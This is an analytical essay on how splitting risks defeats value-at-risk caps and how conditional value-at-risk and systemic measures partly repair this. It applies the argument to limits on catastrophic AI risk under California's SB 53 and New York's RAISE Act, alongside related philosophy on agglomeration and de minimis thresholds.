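Each subsidiary has a 1% chance of losing K, which does not exceed the tail level, so its VaR is 0. The ten VaRs add up to 0, but the company still has a 10% chance of losing K.

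The construction works because no two subsidiaries ever lose in the same case. If each subsidiary instead took a tenth of the loss whenever it occurred, each would lose K/10 with probability 10%. Each would then have a VaR of K/10, and the VaRs would sum to K, as before the split. Wang and Wei (2020), in *Characterizing optimal allocations in quantile-based risk sharing*, stress that the best arrangement under VaR makes losses mutually exclusive, whereas in classic theories of risk sharing it makes everyone's losses rise and fall together.

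Nine subsidiaries would not be enough. Nine slices of 1% cover only 9% of cases, and whoever bears the loss in the remaining 1% has a VaR above zero. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, prove the general rule. If a company may divide a loss L among n entities in any way it likes, and entity i has the tail level εᵢ, then

lowest possible sum of the separate VaRs = VaR of L at tail level ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

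The sum cannot be lower than this, because of the same rule about adding tail levels that lets a regulator divide a cap safely. Embrechts and his co-authors show that a company can reach this minimum by ordering the cases from worst to best. Entity 1 takes the whole loss in the worst cases, up to a total probability of ε₁. Entity 2 takes the whole loss in the next worst cases, up to a total probability of ε₂, and so on. Each entity except the last has a VaR of 0. The last entity takes the whole loss in all remaining cases, so its VaR equals that of L at the combined tail level.

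The effect of splitting can be sudden. The AI system with a 0.8% chance of $100 million in damage and a 4.2% chance of $10 million has a VaR at 1% of $10 million. Dividing the damage among four entities does not lower the total VaR, because the system's VaR at 4% is still $10 million. With five entities, the sum of their VaRs falls to zero. One entity takes all the $100 million cases and 0.2 percentage points of the $10 million cases, and the other four each take 1 percentage point of the remaining $10 million cases.

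The tail levels can also differ, for example if the entities have different regulators. If three subsidiaries' regulators use 1%, 2% and 5%, splitting the risk among the subsidiaries can reduce the sum of their VaRs to the VaR of the whole risk at 8%.

### When the slices cover every case

With enough entities, the slices cover all possible cases, so even a loss that is certain to occur can be kept out of the ratings. *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (Weber, 2017) applies this to Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, which require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% probability of avoiding ruin over a year. This amounts to VaR at a tail level of 0.5%, so the tail levels of 200 entities add up to 100%.

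In Weber's construction, the company first finds its loss in the best possible case, say $20 million, and subtracts it from the loss in every case. It then divides what remains into 200 slices, each with a probability of 0.5%, and gives each entity the whole remaining loss in one slice. Finally, it divides the $20 million equally, so that each entity also bears $100,000 in every case. Each entity's loss exceeds $100,000 with probability at most 0.5%, so its VaR is $100,000. The 200 VaRs add up to $20 million, the rating that the company would get if its best case were certain. This total is the same whether the worst case is a loss of $500 million or $500 billion.

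The result applies to every risk measure that ignores some worst fraction of cases, of which VaR is the best known. Some theorists have proposed averaging the VaR over a band of tail levels, for example from 1% to 2%, to make the measure less sensitive to any single level. Each of the ten subsidiaries in the table has a VaR of 0 throughout that band, so its average is also 0. CVaR counts the worst cases, and splitting a risk cannot make the CVaRs of the parts add up to less than the CVaR of the whole.

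In the lecture slides *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, Wang (2016) defines the regulatory arbitrage of a risk measure as the gap between its rating of the whole and the lowest possible sum of its ratings of the parts. For VaR, this gap is infinite for every risk. This can happen, for example, if subsidiaries can pay one another. Suppose a company's 100 subsidiaries agree that in each of 100 equally likely cases, a different one will pay $1 million to each of the other 99. The payments cancel, so the company's total loss from them is always zero. Each subsidiary gains $1 million with probability 99% and loses $99 million with probability 1%. At a tail level of 1%, each subsidiary's VaR is minus $1 million, so the VaRs sum to minus $100 million. Multiplying the payments by 1,000 brings the sum to minus $100 billion. By adding large enough payments of this kind to a real risk, a company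 could cancel out any VaR rating.

Wang also states that, for a broad family of measures built from weighted averages of VaRs, the gap stays finite exactly when the measured risk of a loss is never below its expected value. VaR violates this condition, since a 1% chance of losing K has an expected loss of K/100 and a VaR of 0. Within that family, only the coherent measures leave no gap.

The infinite gap is possible only when entities can record large gains. An AI regulator who counts only harm records no negative losses, so the ratings of the parts cannot add up to less than zero. But they can still add up to zero, however large or probable the catastrophe is.

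### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that a company can reassign its losses by contract however it likes. Weber, for example, assumes "legally binding transfer agreements" that can depend on the outcome in any detail. The company must also be able to divide the possible outcomes into events of whatever probability it needs, and the regulator must rate each entity separately and add up the results. Transfers are free in these models but not in practice. *Risk Sharing for Capital Requirements with Multidimensional Security Markets* (Liebrich and Svindland, 2018) studies how an institution should split itself into subsidiaries when splitting has costs, but its theory covers only rules under which a mixture of two acceptable losses is also acceptable, which excludes VaR.

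Weber concedes that some of the contracts are far-fetched. The largest reductions require some entities to face unlimited losses, which a limit on debt would prevent. The milder result, in which the sum falls to the rating of the best case, requires only bounded payments. Even these contracts pay out according to the company's own balance sheet, and Weber leaves it to later research to base them on quantities that managers cannot easily manipulate.

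The contracts also depend on correct probabilities. Embrechts and colleagues prove that when losses vary continuously and at least one entity uses VaR, no best division is robust, so a small error in the model can eliminate the benefit. With a loss of fixed size, a subsidiary's VaR would jump from 0 to K if its 1% slice really had a probability of 1.1%. But the company can add a margin of safety with just one more slice, since splitting the risk into eleven slices instead of ten gives each a probability of about 0.9%.

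The same slices can emerge without one company controlling all the entities. Embrechts and colleagues also model separate firms that trade losses with one another, and find this result under some conditions on how often losses occur. Each firm tries only to lower its own capital requirement, and must end up with between none and all of the total loss. If every firm uses VaR and the chance of any loss is at most the sum of the firms' tail levels, the price of passing on a loss is zero, because no firm would pay anything to get rid of its slice. Slicing is still a market outcome if the firms also care about their average losses.

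The obvious countermeasure is to rate the whole group from consolidated accounts, which combine the assets and debts of all its companies as if they were one. Transfers within the group then cancel out, and the company in the table has a VaR of K again. Solvency II can require this for groups of insurers. Weber gives three reasons why it may not be enough:

- VaR rewards companies for avoiding consolidation. Under a coherent measure, the group's rating is never higher than the sum of its members' ratings, so a group gains by presenting itself as one. Under VaR, it can gain by taking a form that the law does not classify as a group, for instance a network of companies with several owners, some of them outside Europe.
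- Separate firms can reach the same slices by trading, and no group accounts would show it.
- Consolidated accounts treat the group as one company, although each member has limited liability. The group can shift losses into one member and let it go bankrupt at the expense of outsiders. Weber therefore argues that consolidated accounts should come with joint liability for the whole group.

Embrechts and colleagues likewise conclude that a regulator who uses VaR has to restrict how far a firm can break itself up.

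### Dividing an AI catastrophe on paper

No contract can reassign the harm from an AI catastrophe in this sense. A developer's subsidiary can promise to pay for the damage in certain cases, but the same people die whichever company pays. The theorems therefore apply directly to capital requirements and not to the harm.

A cap on probability does, however, depend on someone deciding which possible catastrophes to count together. If the developer makes that decision, it can produce on paper what the insurer produces by contract. Righi and Moresco (2020), in *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, observe that the fragments of a divided risk could be business lines, agents or the times at which a firm sells its holdings. The corresponding fragments for an AI developer are legal entities, model releases, categories of threat and incidents. Suppose that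 the cap is 1% and that a catastrophe means more than $1 billion in damage:

| Divided by | What the developer reports | Largest part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Ten subsidiaries, each running one model with a 0.9% chance of catastrophe | 0.9% | Up to 9% |
| Model release | Four releases, each adding 0.5 percentage points | 0.5% | 2% |
| Threat category | Biological weapons 0.9%, cyberattacks 0.8%, loss of control 0.7% | 0.9% | Up to 2.4% |
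| Incident | Twenty attacks, each causing $100 million in damage | $100 million | $2 billion |

Threat categories are the closest match to the slices in the theorem. Analysts usually assign a catastrophe to one main cause, so the categories rarely overlap and the total risk is close to the sum of their probabilities. The categories are also easy to subdivide. A 2% risk from biological weapons exceeds a 1% cap, but a developer could report it as four risks of 0.5%, one for each family of pathogens. This could happen without any intent to evade the cap, because developers' frameworks already tend to judge risks one at a time.

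Dividing by incident reduces the size of each loss but not its probability. Even if all twenty attacks in the table were certain to happen, the developer would report no chance of a catastrophe. Lowering the limit on probability would not help. The regulator would have to add up the damage over a longer period or a whole campaign of attacks.

The finding about markets may carry over too, though this is an inference, not a result from any of the papers. A developer close to its cap has a reason to leave a dangerous line of work to a rival that still has room under its own cap. If one company specialises in biology, another in cyber operations and a third in autonomous research, each may comply while the total risk grows, even if they never coordinate.

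### What the state laws count together

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, including California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both of these require developers to publish safety frameworks, assess their models and report serious incidents, but neither caps the probability of a catastrophe. A legislature that wanted to add a cap would probably start from the definitions in these laws, so it matters which risks those definitions combine.

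California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) share most of their wording. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer, which has the most duties, is one that "together with its affiliates" had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are people or companies that control one another or are under common control, directly or through intermediaries. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

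| Way of splitting | Example | Do the two laws combine the parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue among subsidiaries | Ten subsidiaries with $60 million each | Yes, if they are under common control |
| One training run into stages | 7 × 10²⁵ operations, then 4 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes |
| One project into several models | Two models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each | No |
| One risk among models or threat categories | 0.9% from each of ten models | No duty to add them up |
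| One campaign into incidents | Thirty attacks that each kill two people | Only if they count as a single incident |

The affiliate rule stops a company from escaping the large-developer duties by splitting its revenue among affiliates, but it adds up their revenue, not their risk. If ten subsidiaries each trained a frontier model, the rule would make each of them a large developer, but each could still assess its own model alone. The rule also does not cover a project that a company sells to independent owners. If the buyer had no revenue in the previous year, it would not be a large developer, although anyone who trains a frontier model must still publish basic reports and disclose critical incidents.

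New York's law goes somewhat further by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's definitions lack this phrase, which might cover companies that divide a project by agreement. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them. A privately held company has to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and a publicly traded one only those with 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of a model changes. These disclosures should make common control easier to spot.

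Other parts of the New York law also make splitting possible. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that serves customers in New York cannot avoid the law by training its models elsewhere, but the law does not cover a model that the company uses only internally, in another state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also notes an exemption, absent from SB 53, for accredited universities engaged in academic research.

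Both laws leave releases largely to the developer's judgment. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but a large developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A series of small updates might therefore never trigger a report. The words "materially contribute" create a similar gap when an attacker uses models from different companies. If the attacker combines help from ten models, each may have contributed too little to count.

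An earlier draft of California's SB 53 defined an incident more broadly, covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording could have covered all thirty attacks in the table if one group had planned them. The draft set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, which thirty such attacks would not have reached but sixty would. A later version, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, lowered the threshold to 50 and covered only a single incident. The final law reaches smaller disasters than the draft but is easier to avoid by spreading the harm across several incidents.

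Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. These audits could expose a risk that a developer has split on paper, but only if auditors may examine several models and related companies together.

A 1% cap built on the California and New York definitions would apply separately to each developer, model and incident. A company could not avoid it by moving revenue among subsidiaries, but it could still comply while running ten models with a 0.9% risk each.

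### Two skiers

A legislature can define what counts as one risk by listing affiliates and incidents. Moral philosophers have asked whether there is a right answer for such definitions to follow. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the problem in 2006 as an objection to absolutism, the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong no matter how much good they would do.

In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolutist may allow the shot if the skier is doing it on purpose but forbids it if he is innocent, and nobody can be certain which is true. An absolutist who refused to accept any chance of killing an innocent person could hardly allow anyone to drive a car, so the natural solution is a threshold. Suppose the shot is permissible if the chance that the skier is innocent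 is at most 5%.

Now there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening a different group of ten people. Each has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Shooting either one alone is permissible. But the chance that shooting both will kill at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both. The figures are the same as for the two 4% losses that each have a VaR of 0 at a 5% tail level. Philosophers use the term "agglomeration problem" for cases like this, where acts that are each permissible become impermissible when combined.

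Jackson and Smith conclude that an absolutist cannot deal with uncertainty by setting a threshold. The verdict depends on whether two shots count as two acts or one, a distinction that seems too trivial to decide whether twenty people live. Treating everything a person ever does as one act would remove the inconsistency. But someone who had already shot one skier would then have used up most of a 5% limit and would have to let the second avalanche kill ten people, even though the case for the second shot was as good as the case for the first.

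### Protecting people one by one

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to this objection in 2008. They argued that people owe it to each potential victim separately not to kill the innocent. The first skier can object to a 4% chance that he is innocent and will die anyway. Shooting the second skier does not raise that chance, and neither skier faces a risk of 7.84%. On their view, shooting both skiers is therefore permissible if each shot is permissible with respect to the person it kills.

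The reply removes the inconsistency, but it permits shooting all of 100 skiers on 100 slopes, which would kill four innocent people on average, and at least one with probability 98.3%. An individualist accepts this because each shot also saves ten people and no skier has a stronger complaint than before, but a regulator who cares about the total number of deaths may not accept it.

The individualist reply has different implications for AI, because the skiers are different people but an AI catastrophe might kill everyone. Suppose that ten developers each run an independent 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the limit on any person's risk is 1%. If each developer endangers a different city, each resident faces a 0.9% risk and the individualist has no objection, even though the chance that at least one city suffers a catastrophe is 8.6%. If every developer endangers everyone, each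 person faces the full 8.6% risk. Each person's risk then equals the total risk, so the reply does not support a separate 1% cap for each developer.

A defender of separate caps could answer that constraints also apply to agents one by one. Each developer imposes only a 0.9% risk on any person, so perhaps no developer wrongs anyone. This answer is more plausible for ten independent companies than for one company that makes ten releases, where it fails because a single agent imposes all ten risks on the same people. But a regulator that permits all ten companies is also a single agent whose decisions affect the same people, and it cannot excuse the combined 8.6% risk by dividing it among ten permits. The individualist reply therefore supports adding up the risks whenever both the victims and the authority are the same.

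The two views differ again when risk accumulates over many generations. Suppose the regulator limits each person's risk to 1% over a life of 80 years, which allows an annual risk of about 0.0126%. Over 1,000 years, the chance of an extinction catastrophe would reach 11.8%, even though everyone would face at most a 1% risk at birth. A person born in year 900 can complain about the risk in their own lifetime but not about the risks that earlier generations ran and survived. Anyone who wants to limit the total over many centuries has to appeal to something other than the claims of individuals, such as the value of humanity's survival.

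### When a risk is small enough to ignore

A VaR limit ignores any chance of loss smaller than the tail level. Risk managers often do the same under the de minimis principle, which allows people to ignore sufficiently small risks. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argued in 2020 that this principle should not be part of a theory of how people ought to decide, because there is a dilemma over where to apply its threshold.

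If people apply the threshold locally, to each risk by itself, they can end up ignoring a certain death. Suppose a lottery will select exactly one person out of a million to die, and the threshold is one in 100,000. Each person's risk is one in a million, which is below the threshold, so applying it locally means ignoring every risk even though one person is sure to die. The arithmetic is the same in Weber's construction, where the slices cover every case and each is too improbable to count.

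If people instead apply the threshold to all the risks together, they avoid this mistake but have to know the total before they may ignore any risk. Ordinary people and organisations cannot collect that much information. The principle was attractive because it seemed to spare them that effort.

The risk researchers Aven and Seif defend the principle as practical guidance to be applied with judgment. This is a fair answer to the lottery, since a sensible analyst would see that the million risks belong together. It is less reassuring about regulation, because a developer, unlike the analyst in the lottery, gains by finding reasons to list its risks separately. Judgment about which risks to group protects the public only if someone other than the developer exercises it.

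A regulator can also avoid part of the dilemma by using local thresholds that add up to a global one. If the million lottery tickets share a total allowance of one in 100,000, each ticket gets one in 100 billion. Each ticket's actual risk of one in a million is 100,000 times its allowance, so it fails a local check. The regulator still has to know how many tickets there are, and for AI it will not have a complete list of the ways things could go wrong. But it can give each group of affiliated companies one share for everything the group does, instead of a separate share for every model or threat category. The group then gains nothing by dividing a risk among more models or categories, because the parts still have to fit within the same share.

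## What conditional value-at-risk repairs and what it leaves open

Splitting a risk into parts can reduce the sum of the VaRs to zero, but it cannot reduce the sum of the CVaRs below the CVaR of the whole, because CVaR is subadditive. Subadditivity does not help if a regulator gives every developer the full cap rather than a share of it, and it does not address how one developer's conduct changes another's risk.

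### Why CVaR is subadditive

Embrechts and Wang (2015) write in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* that many risk professionals know that CVaR is subadditive but not how to prove it. One of their proofs starts from a list of equally likely cases.

Suppose there are 100 such cases and the tail level is 5%. The CVaR of a loss is then the average of its five largest values. Pick the five cases in which two risks together lose the most. The combined loss in these cases is what the first risk loses in them plus what the second risk loses in them. The first risk cannot lose more in these five cases than in its own five worst cases, and neither can the second. Adding the two amounts and dividing by five gives

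CVaR(L₁ + L₂) ≤ CVaR(L₁) + CVaR(L₂)

This argument holds however the losses depend on each other. It works because no other five cases can have a larger total loss than the five worst. It does not work for VaR, which with 100 cases is the sixth-largest loss, because nothing similar is true of that single value.

Dowd's example of two independent risks, each with a 4% chance of losing 100, shows the difference. At a tail level of 5%, CVaR is the average loss in the worst 500 of 10,000 equally likely cases. Each risk loses 100 in 400 cases, so its CVaR is 400 × 100 / 500, or 80. Both risks lose 100 in the same 16 cases, so the worst 500 cases for the combination are 16 losses of 200 and 484 losses of 100, which average 103.2. This combined CVaR is well below 160, the sum of the separate CVaRs, whereas the combined VaR of 100 is above the sum of the separate VaRs, which is zero.

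For losses in general, Embrechts and Wang use longer and longer lists of cases as an approximation. They also give a proof that needs no list and relies on the formula that turns CVaR into a minimisation over a trial amount β. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, showed that this formula holds even when losses come in lumps. Let β₁ and β₂ be the trial amounts that give the minimum for each risk separately. The amount by which the combined loss exceeds β₁ + β₂ is never more than the sum of the amounts by which each loss exceeds its own trial amount:

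max(L₁ + L₂ − β₁ − β₂, 0) ≤ max(L₁ − β₁, 0) + max(L₂ − β₂, 0)

At the trial amount β₁ + β₂, the formula for the combined loss therefore gives at most CVaR(L₁) + CVaR(L₂). The combined CVaR is the minimum over all trial amounts, so it cannot exceed that sum. In Dowd's example, the best trial amount for each risk is 0. Using 0 for the combination gives 160, but the minimum is 103.2, at β = 100.

Both proofs depend on counting exactly the worst fraction ε of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show what goes wrong with the cruder average of all losses at or above the VaR. Their example has two bonds that never default together. If each has a 4% chance of losing 100 and the tail level is 5%, the results are:

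| Measure | Each bond | Sum | Both bonds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of all losses at or above the VaR | 4 | 8 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 100 |

Each bond has a VaR of zero, so the cruder average, which is taken over all losses at or above the VaR, includes every case with no loss and equals the expected loss.

Acerbi and Tasche also prove that CVaR, unlike VaR, never jumps when a regulator changes the tail level slightly, whatever the distribution of losses.

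### The guarantee

If n developers comply with CVaR limits m₁, …, mₙ that add up to M, the CVaR of their total loss is at most M, however their losses depend on one another. CVaR at tail level ε is never below VaR at that level, so the total loss exceeds M with probability at most ε. To get that result with VaR, a regulator has to divide both the tail level and the damage limit among the developers. A regulator who uses CVaR can apply the full tail level ε to every developer and divide only the damage limit.

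The bound cannot be tightened without information about how the losses depend on each other. Tasche points out that the total's CVaR equals the bound when losses always rise and fall together. If Dowd's two losses always occurred together, the pair would have a 4% chance of losing 200 and a CVaR of 160, equal to the sum of the individual CVaRs. Tasche also reports that CVaR is the smallest, and therefore most lenient, coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and never falls below VaR.

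Organisations tend to add up separate ratings anyway. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) reports that banks that could not calculate a VaR for the whole firm commonly added the VaRs of their branches. Its example shows how this can understate the risk. Two bonds never default together, and each has a 3% chance of losing 30 and a 2% chance of losing 10. At a tail level of 5%, measured from the bonds' expected values, each bond has a VaR of 8.9. These add up to 17.8, but the combined VaR is 27.8. The CVaRs are 20.9 each, and their sum of 41.8 is safely above the combined CVaR, which is also 27.8.

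The guarantee holds only if the regulator measures each developer's CVaR at a tail level no larger than the one used for the total. CVaR falls as the tail level rises, because the average then includes milder cases. If the total limit uses a tail level of 1% but one developer's CVaR uses 5%, a limit of 0.1 K allows that developer a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe of size K instead of 0.1%. The regulator must also include every developer and have sound estimates, and the average losses must be finite. The guarantee covers the losses of one period as assessed at its start, so it does not remove the conflicts between this year's CVaR and next year's.

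### Catastrophes that can happen only once

So far, the total loss has been the sum of the developers' losses, but losses from extinction do not add up this way. The guarantee still holds, but proving it takes an extra step, which follows from the monotonicity condition and is unnecessary in the finance papers.

Let each developer's loss be K if it causes the catastrophe and zero otherwise. The sum of the losses is K times the number of developers that fail, while the true loss is K if at least one fails. The true loss is never larger than the sum, so its CVaR is never larger either:

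CVaR(true loss) ≤ CVaR(L₁ + … + Lₙ) ≤ m₁ + … + mₙ

For example, two developers that each have a 0.4% chance of causing extinction each have a CVaR of 0.4 K at a tail level of 1%, and these sum to 0.8 K. If they never fail together, their combined CVaR is also 0.8 K. If they always fail together, it is only 0.4 K, so a limit on the sum is twice as strict as it needs to be. The same reasoning applies to accidents whose harms partly overlap, such as two attacks on one city.

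The guarantee can fail if incidents make each other worse. Suppose that each of two attacks would kill 1,000 people by itself, but together in the same week they would overwhelm the hospitals and kill 5,000. If the attacks always coincide, with a probability of 0.5%, each developer's own estimate gives a CVaR of 500 deaths, for a sum of 1,000. The true CVaR is 2,500. Subadditivity limits the CVaR of the summed losses, but here the total harm is larger than that sum. A regulator would have to estimate the extra 3,000 deaths separately and count them against the total limit.

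### Slicing no longer helps

When a company divides a loss among subsidiaries, the parts add up to the whole in every case. By subadditivity, the CVaRs of the parts then add up to at least the CVaR of the whole, however the company draws up its contracts. For the company with a 10% chance of losing K, at a tail level of 1%:

| Division of the loss | Sum of VaRs | Sum of CVaRs |
|---|---|---|
| None | K | K |
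| Ten subsidiaries each bear a tenth of every loss | K | K |
| Ten slices with a probability of 1% each | 0 | 10 K |
| 100 slices with a probability of 0.1% each | 0 | 10 K |

The slices that eliminate the VaR increase the total CVaR tenfold, because each subsidiary's bad cases now count in full towards its own worst 1%. The 100 subsidiaries whose mutual payments brought the sum of their VaRs to minus $100 million have CVaRs that sum to $9.9 billion, although the group as a whole cannot lose anything.

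Weber therefore recommends basing capital rules on coherent or convex risk measures, and notes that Switzerland's solvency test for insurers and the Basel III rules for banks already use CVaR.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) protects against splitting a risk into smaller parts only if someone adds the parts up. If a regulator instead limits each threat category separately to a CVaR of K/2, a developer with a 0.9% risk from biological weapons can still pass by reporting two families of pathogens at 0.45% each.

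### The same full cap for everyone still fails

The same mistake can occur with developers instead of threat categories. Suppose a catastrophe has a fixed size K, the tail level is 1%, and a regulator wants the total CVaR to be at most K/2. If the regulator limits each of ten independent developers to K/2, each may run a 0.5% risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, almost ten times the 0.5% the regulator intended. If the catastrophe can happen only once, the total CVaR is K. If losses accumulate, it is about 1.11 K, because in some years more than one developer causes a catastrophe.

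This is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits the total CVaR to the sum of the ten limits, 5 K. To keep the total within K/2, the regulator must set limits that add up to K/2, for instance K/20 for each developer. Each may then run a 0.05% risk, so the total risk is at most 0.5% and the total CVaR is at most K/2.

But for a catastrophe of fixed size, a regulator could write the same rule without CVaR by dividing a total probability of 0.5% into ten shares of 0.05%. The repair comes from making the shares add up to the total limit, which the union bound already allowed for probabilities.

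### Losses of different sizes

CVaR earns its place when catastrophes vary in size. Suppose a regulator wants at most a 1% chance that ten developers together kill more than 1,000 people in a year. With a probability budget, each developer may have at most a 0.1% chance of killing more than 100 people. With a CVaR budget, each developer's CVaR at a tail level of 1% may be at most 100 deaths. Both rules deliver the intended limit on the total, but they treat individual developers very differently:

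| A developer's possible harm | CVaR in deaths | Probability budget | CVaR budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 deaths every year | 90 | Passes | Passes |
| 150 deaths with probability 0.5% | 75 | Fails | Passes |
| 1,000 deaths with probability 0.1% | 100 | Passes | Passes |
| 10 million deaths with probability 0.1% | 1,000,000 | Passes | Fails |

The second developer fails the probability budget and the fourth passes, although the fourth's accident would kill more than 60,000 times as many people. Under the CVaR budget, a developer may have a higher probability of an accident if the accident would kill fewer people. The CVaR budget also limits the average number of deaths in the worst 1% of years to 1,000, while the probability budget sets no limit on deaths in those years.

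A regulator could account for the size of harms more simply by budgeting expected deaths, which always add up exactly. If a developer's total chance of causing any harm is at most the tail level ε, the two measures are equivalent, because CVaR is then the expected loss divided by ε. They differ when harm is more frequent. A system with a 50% chance of killing 10 people and one with a 0.05% chance of killing 10,000 both have an expected loss of 5 deaths, but at a tail level of 1%, their CVaRs are 10 and 500. CVaR therefore suits a regulator who wants to limit disasters and leave routine accidents to product safety law.

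Conditional value-at-risk requires an estimate of how large each disaster could be, and an error in that estimate could let a developer near its limit pass.

### Saturation

For a catastrophe with a fixed loss K, CVaR stops rising once the probability reaches the tail level. At a tail level of 1%, total risks of 2% and 50% both have a CVaR of K.

A regulator who watched only the total CVaR would soon miss the risk added by new developers. If independent developers each run a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that can happen only once, the total CVaR is 0.5 K for one developer and just under K for two. It stays at K from the third developer onwards, even with 139 developers, when the chance of catastrophe passes 50%.

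If the limit is below K, a saturated total still exceeds it, so saturation does not let a dangerous total pass. But once the total saturates, a small breach and an enormous one get the same rating. Cutting the total risk from 50% to 2% would not change the CVaR. Sundar Pichai's 10% estimate for catastrophic harm from AI and Dario Amodei's 25% estimate would both be rated K.

A limit at or above K has a different problem, because a catastrophe that happens only once cannot exceed it. If a regulator sets the total limit at exactly K and gives ten developers K/10 each, the shares still hold the total risk to 1%. But if it gives one developer the whole limit, that developer may run any level of risk.

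The method of estimation can also cause saturation. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that in a model with finitely many scenarios, CVaR equals the largest possible loss once the tail level is small enough. If a panel of experts describes 50 equally likely futures, each has a probability of 2%. At a tail level of 1%, CVaR is the loss in the worst future, regardless of what happens in the other 49.

One remedy is to use several tail levels at once, which Rockafellar and Uryasev's method allows. The CVaR of a catastrophe of size K is then:

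| Total probability | Tail level 1% | Tail level 10% | Tail level 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 K | 0.05 K | 0.01 K |
| 2% | K | 0.2 K | 0.04 K |
| 50% | K | K | K |

CVaR is subadditive at each of these levels, so the regulator could divide each limit among developers. For a single catastrophe of fixed size, though, its probability would give the same information in one number.

### One developer's effect on another

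Suppose developer B has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Developer A then enters the market with a 0.1% risk of its own. B cuts back on testing to keep up, and its risk rises to 0.5%.

If a regulator estimates each developer's losses separately, any measure it applies, including VaR, CVaR and expected loss, rates A only on A's own losses. Those losses are the same whether B responds to A by cutting its testing or ignores A completely, so A gets the same rating in both cases. Changing the measure would not help, because the estimate for A contains no information about A's effect on B.

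The increase shows up instead in B's CVaR, which rises from 0.1 K to 0.5 K at a tail level of 1%. If the regulator reassesses both developers, the sum of 0.6 K is still an upper bound on the total. But if each has a limit of 0.2 K, B breaches its limit and A complies, even though the total would have stayed at 0.1 K without A.

Developer A can affect developer B's risk even without a race in which each new team makes the others less careful. For example, A could publish a model that B builds on, or hire away B's safety staff. Knowing how often A and B fail in the same year would not reveal these effects, because A's effect on B is the difference between B's actual risk and what it would have been if A had acted differently.

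### Measuring the combined loss first

A regulator can instead combine the losses first, measure the risk of the result, and then attribute shares of that risk to developers. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013) developed a general theory of this approach in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*. They write mainly about banks, but Moallemi says in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk* that the approach applies wherever the concern is "the risk of the collective behavior of a set of agents".

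Chen and colleagues start with a list of every firm's loss in every possible scenario. For each scenario, an aggregation function turns the losses of all firms into one number. An ordinary risk measure such as CVaR then rates the resulting list of numbers. They prove that any system-wide measure satisfying their conditions consists of these two steps. Most of the conditions resemble those for coherent measures. The new one is consistency, which means that if the regulator prefers one pattern of losses across firms to another in every scenario, the regulator may not rate the preferred pattern as riskier overall.

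The regulator decides what the total means by choosing the aggregation function. For harms that accumulate, it can be the sum of the losses. For extinction, it can be the largest single loss, which equals K whether one developer fails or ten do. The paper does not mention using the largest loss, but doing so meets the paper's conditions, apart from a change of scale.

The function can also represent contagion, in which one firm's loss causes losses elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, a bank can cover a loss by paying its creditors less, or the regulator can inject money. Suppose an injected dollar counts as 1.5 dollars of harm, bank 1 owes all its debts to bank 2, and bank 2 owes only outsiders. If bank 2 loses 100, it pays outsiders 100 less, and the total cost is 100. If bank 1 loses 100 and pays bank 2 less, bank 2 must in turn pay outsiders less, and the two shortfalls total 200.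 Injecting money into bank 1 costs 150, so the regulator does that instead. The same initial loss is therefore 50% more costly at bank 1 than at bank 2, which a regulator would miss by assessing each bank separately.

Together, their conditions imply that two losses never count for more than the sum of what each would count for alone. This excludes some interactions, such as the attacks that overwhelm hospitals. Chen and colleagues suggest extending the theory to measures that do not grow in proportion to the losses, and such measures could include that case.

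*Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2020) contrasts this approach with one that adds capital to each institution before combining the losses. The second approach may be closer to AI safety, if precautions take the place of capital, because developers have to take most precautions before an accident, while a bank regulator can hold a common fund and pay it out after a loss.

### Attributing shares to developers

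Once the regulator has a total, it needs to attribute a share to each developer. The standard method is the Euler allocation. Each developer's share is the rate at which the total risk would rise if all of that developer's losses grew by the same small percentage and everyone else's stayed the same. By Euler's theorem, these shares add up exactly to the total if the risk measure scales in proportion to losses, so that doubling all losses doubles the risk.

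For CVaR, each share has a simple meaning, which Tasche derives. It is the developer's average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases for the total, as opposed to its own worst cases. Take 1,000 equally likely years and a tail level of 1%, so that the worst ten years count:

| Years | Deaths from A | Deaths from B | Deaths from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |
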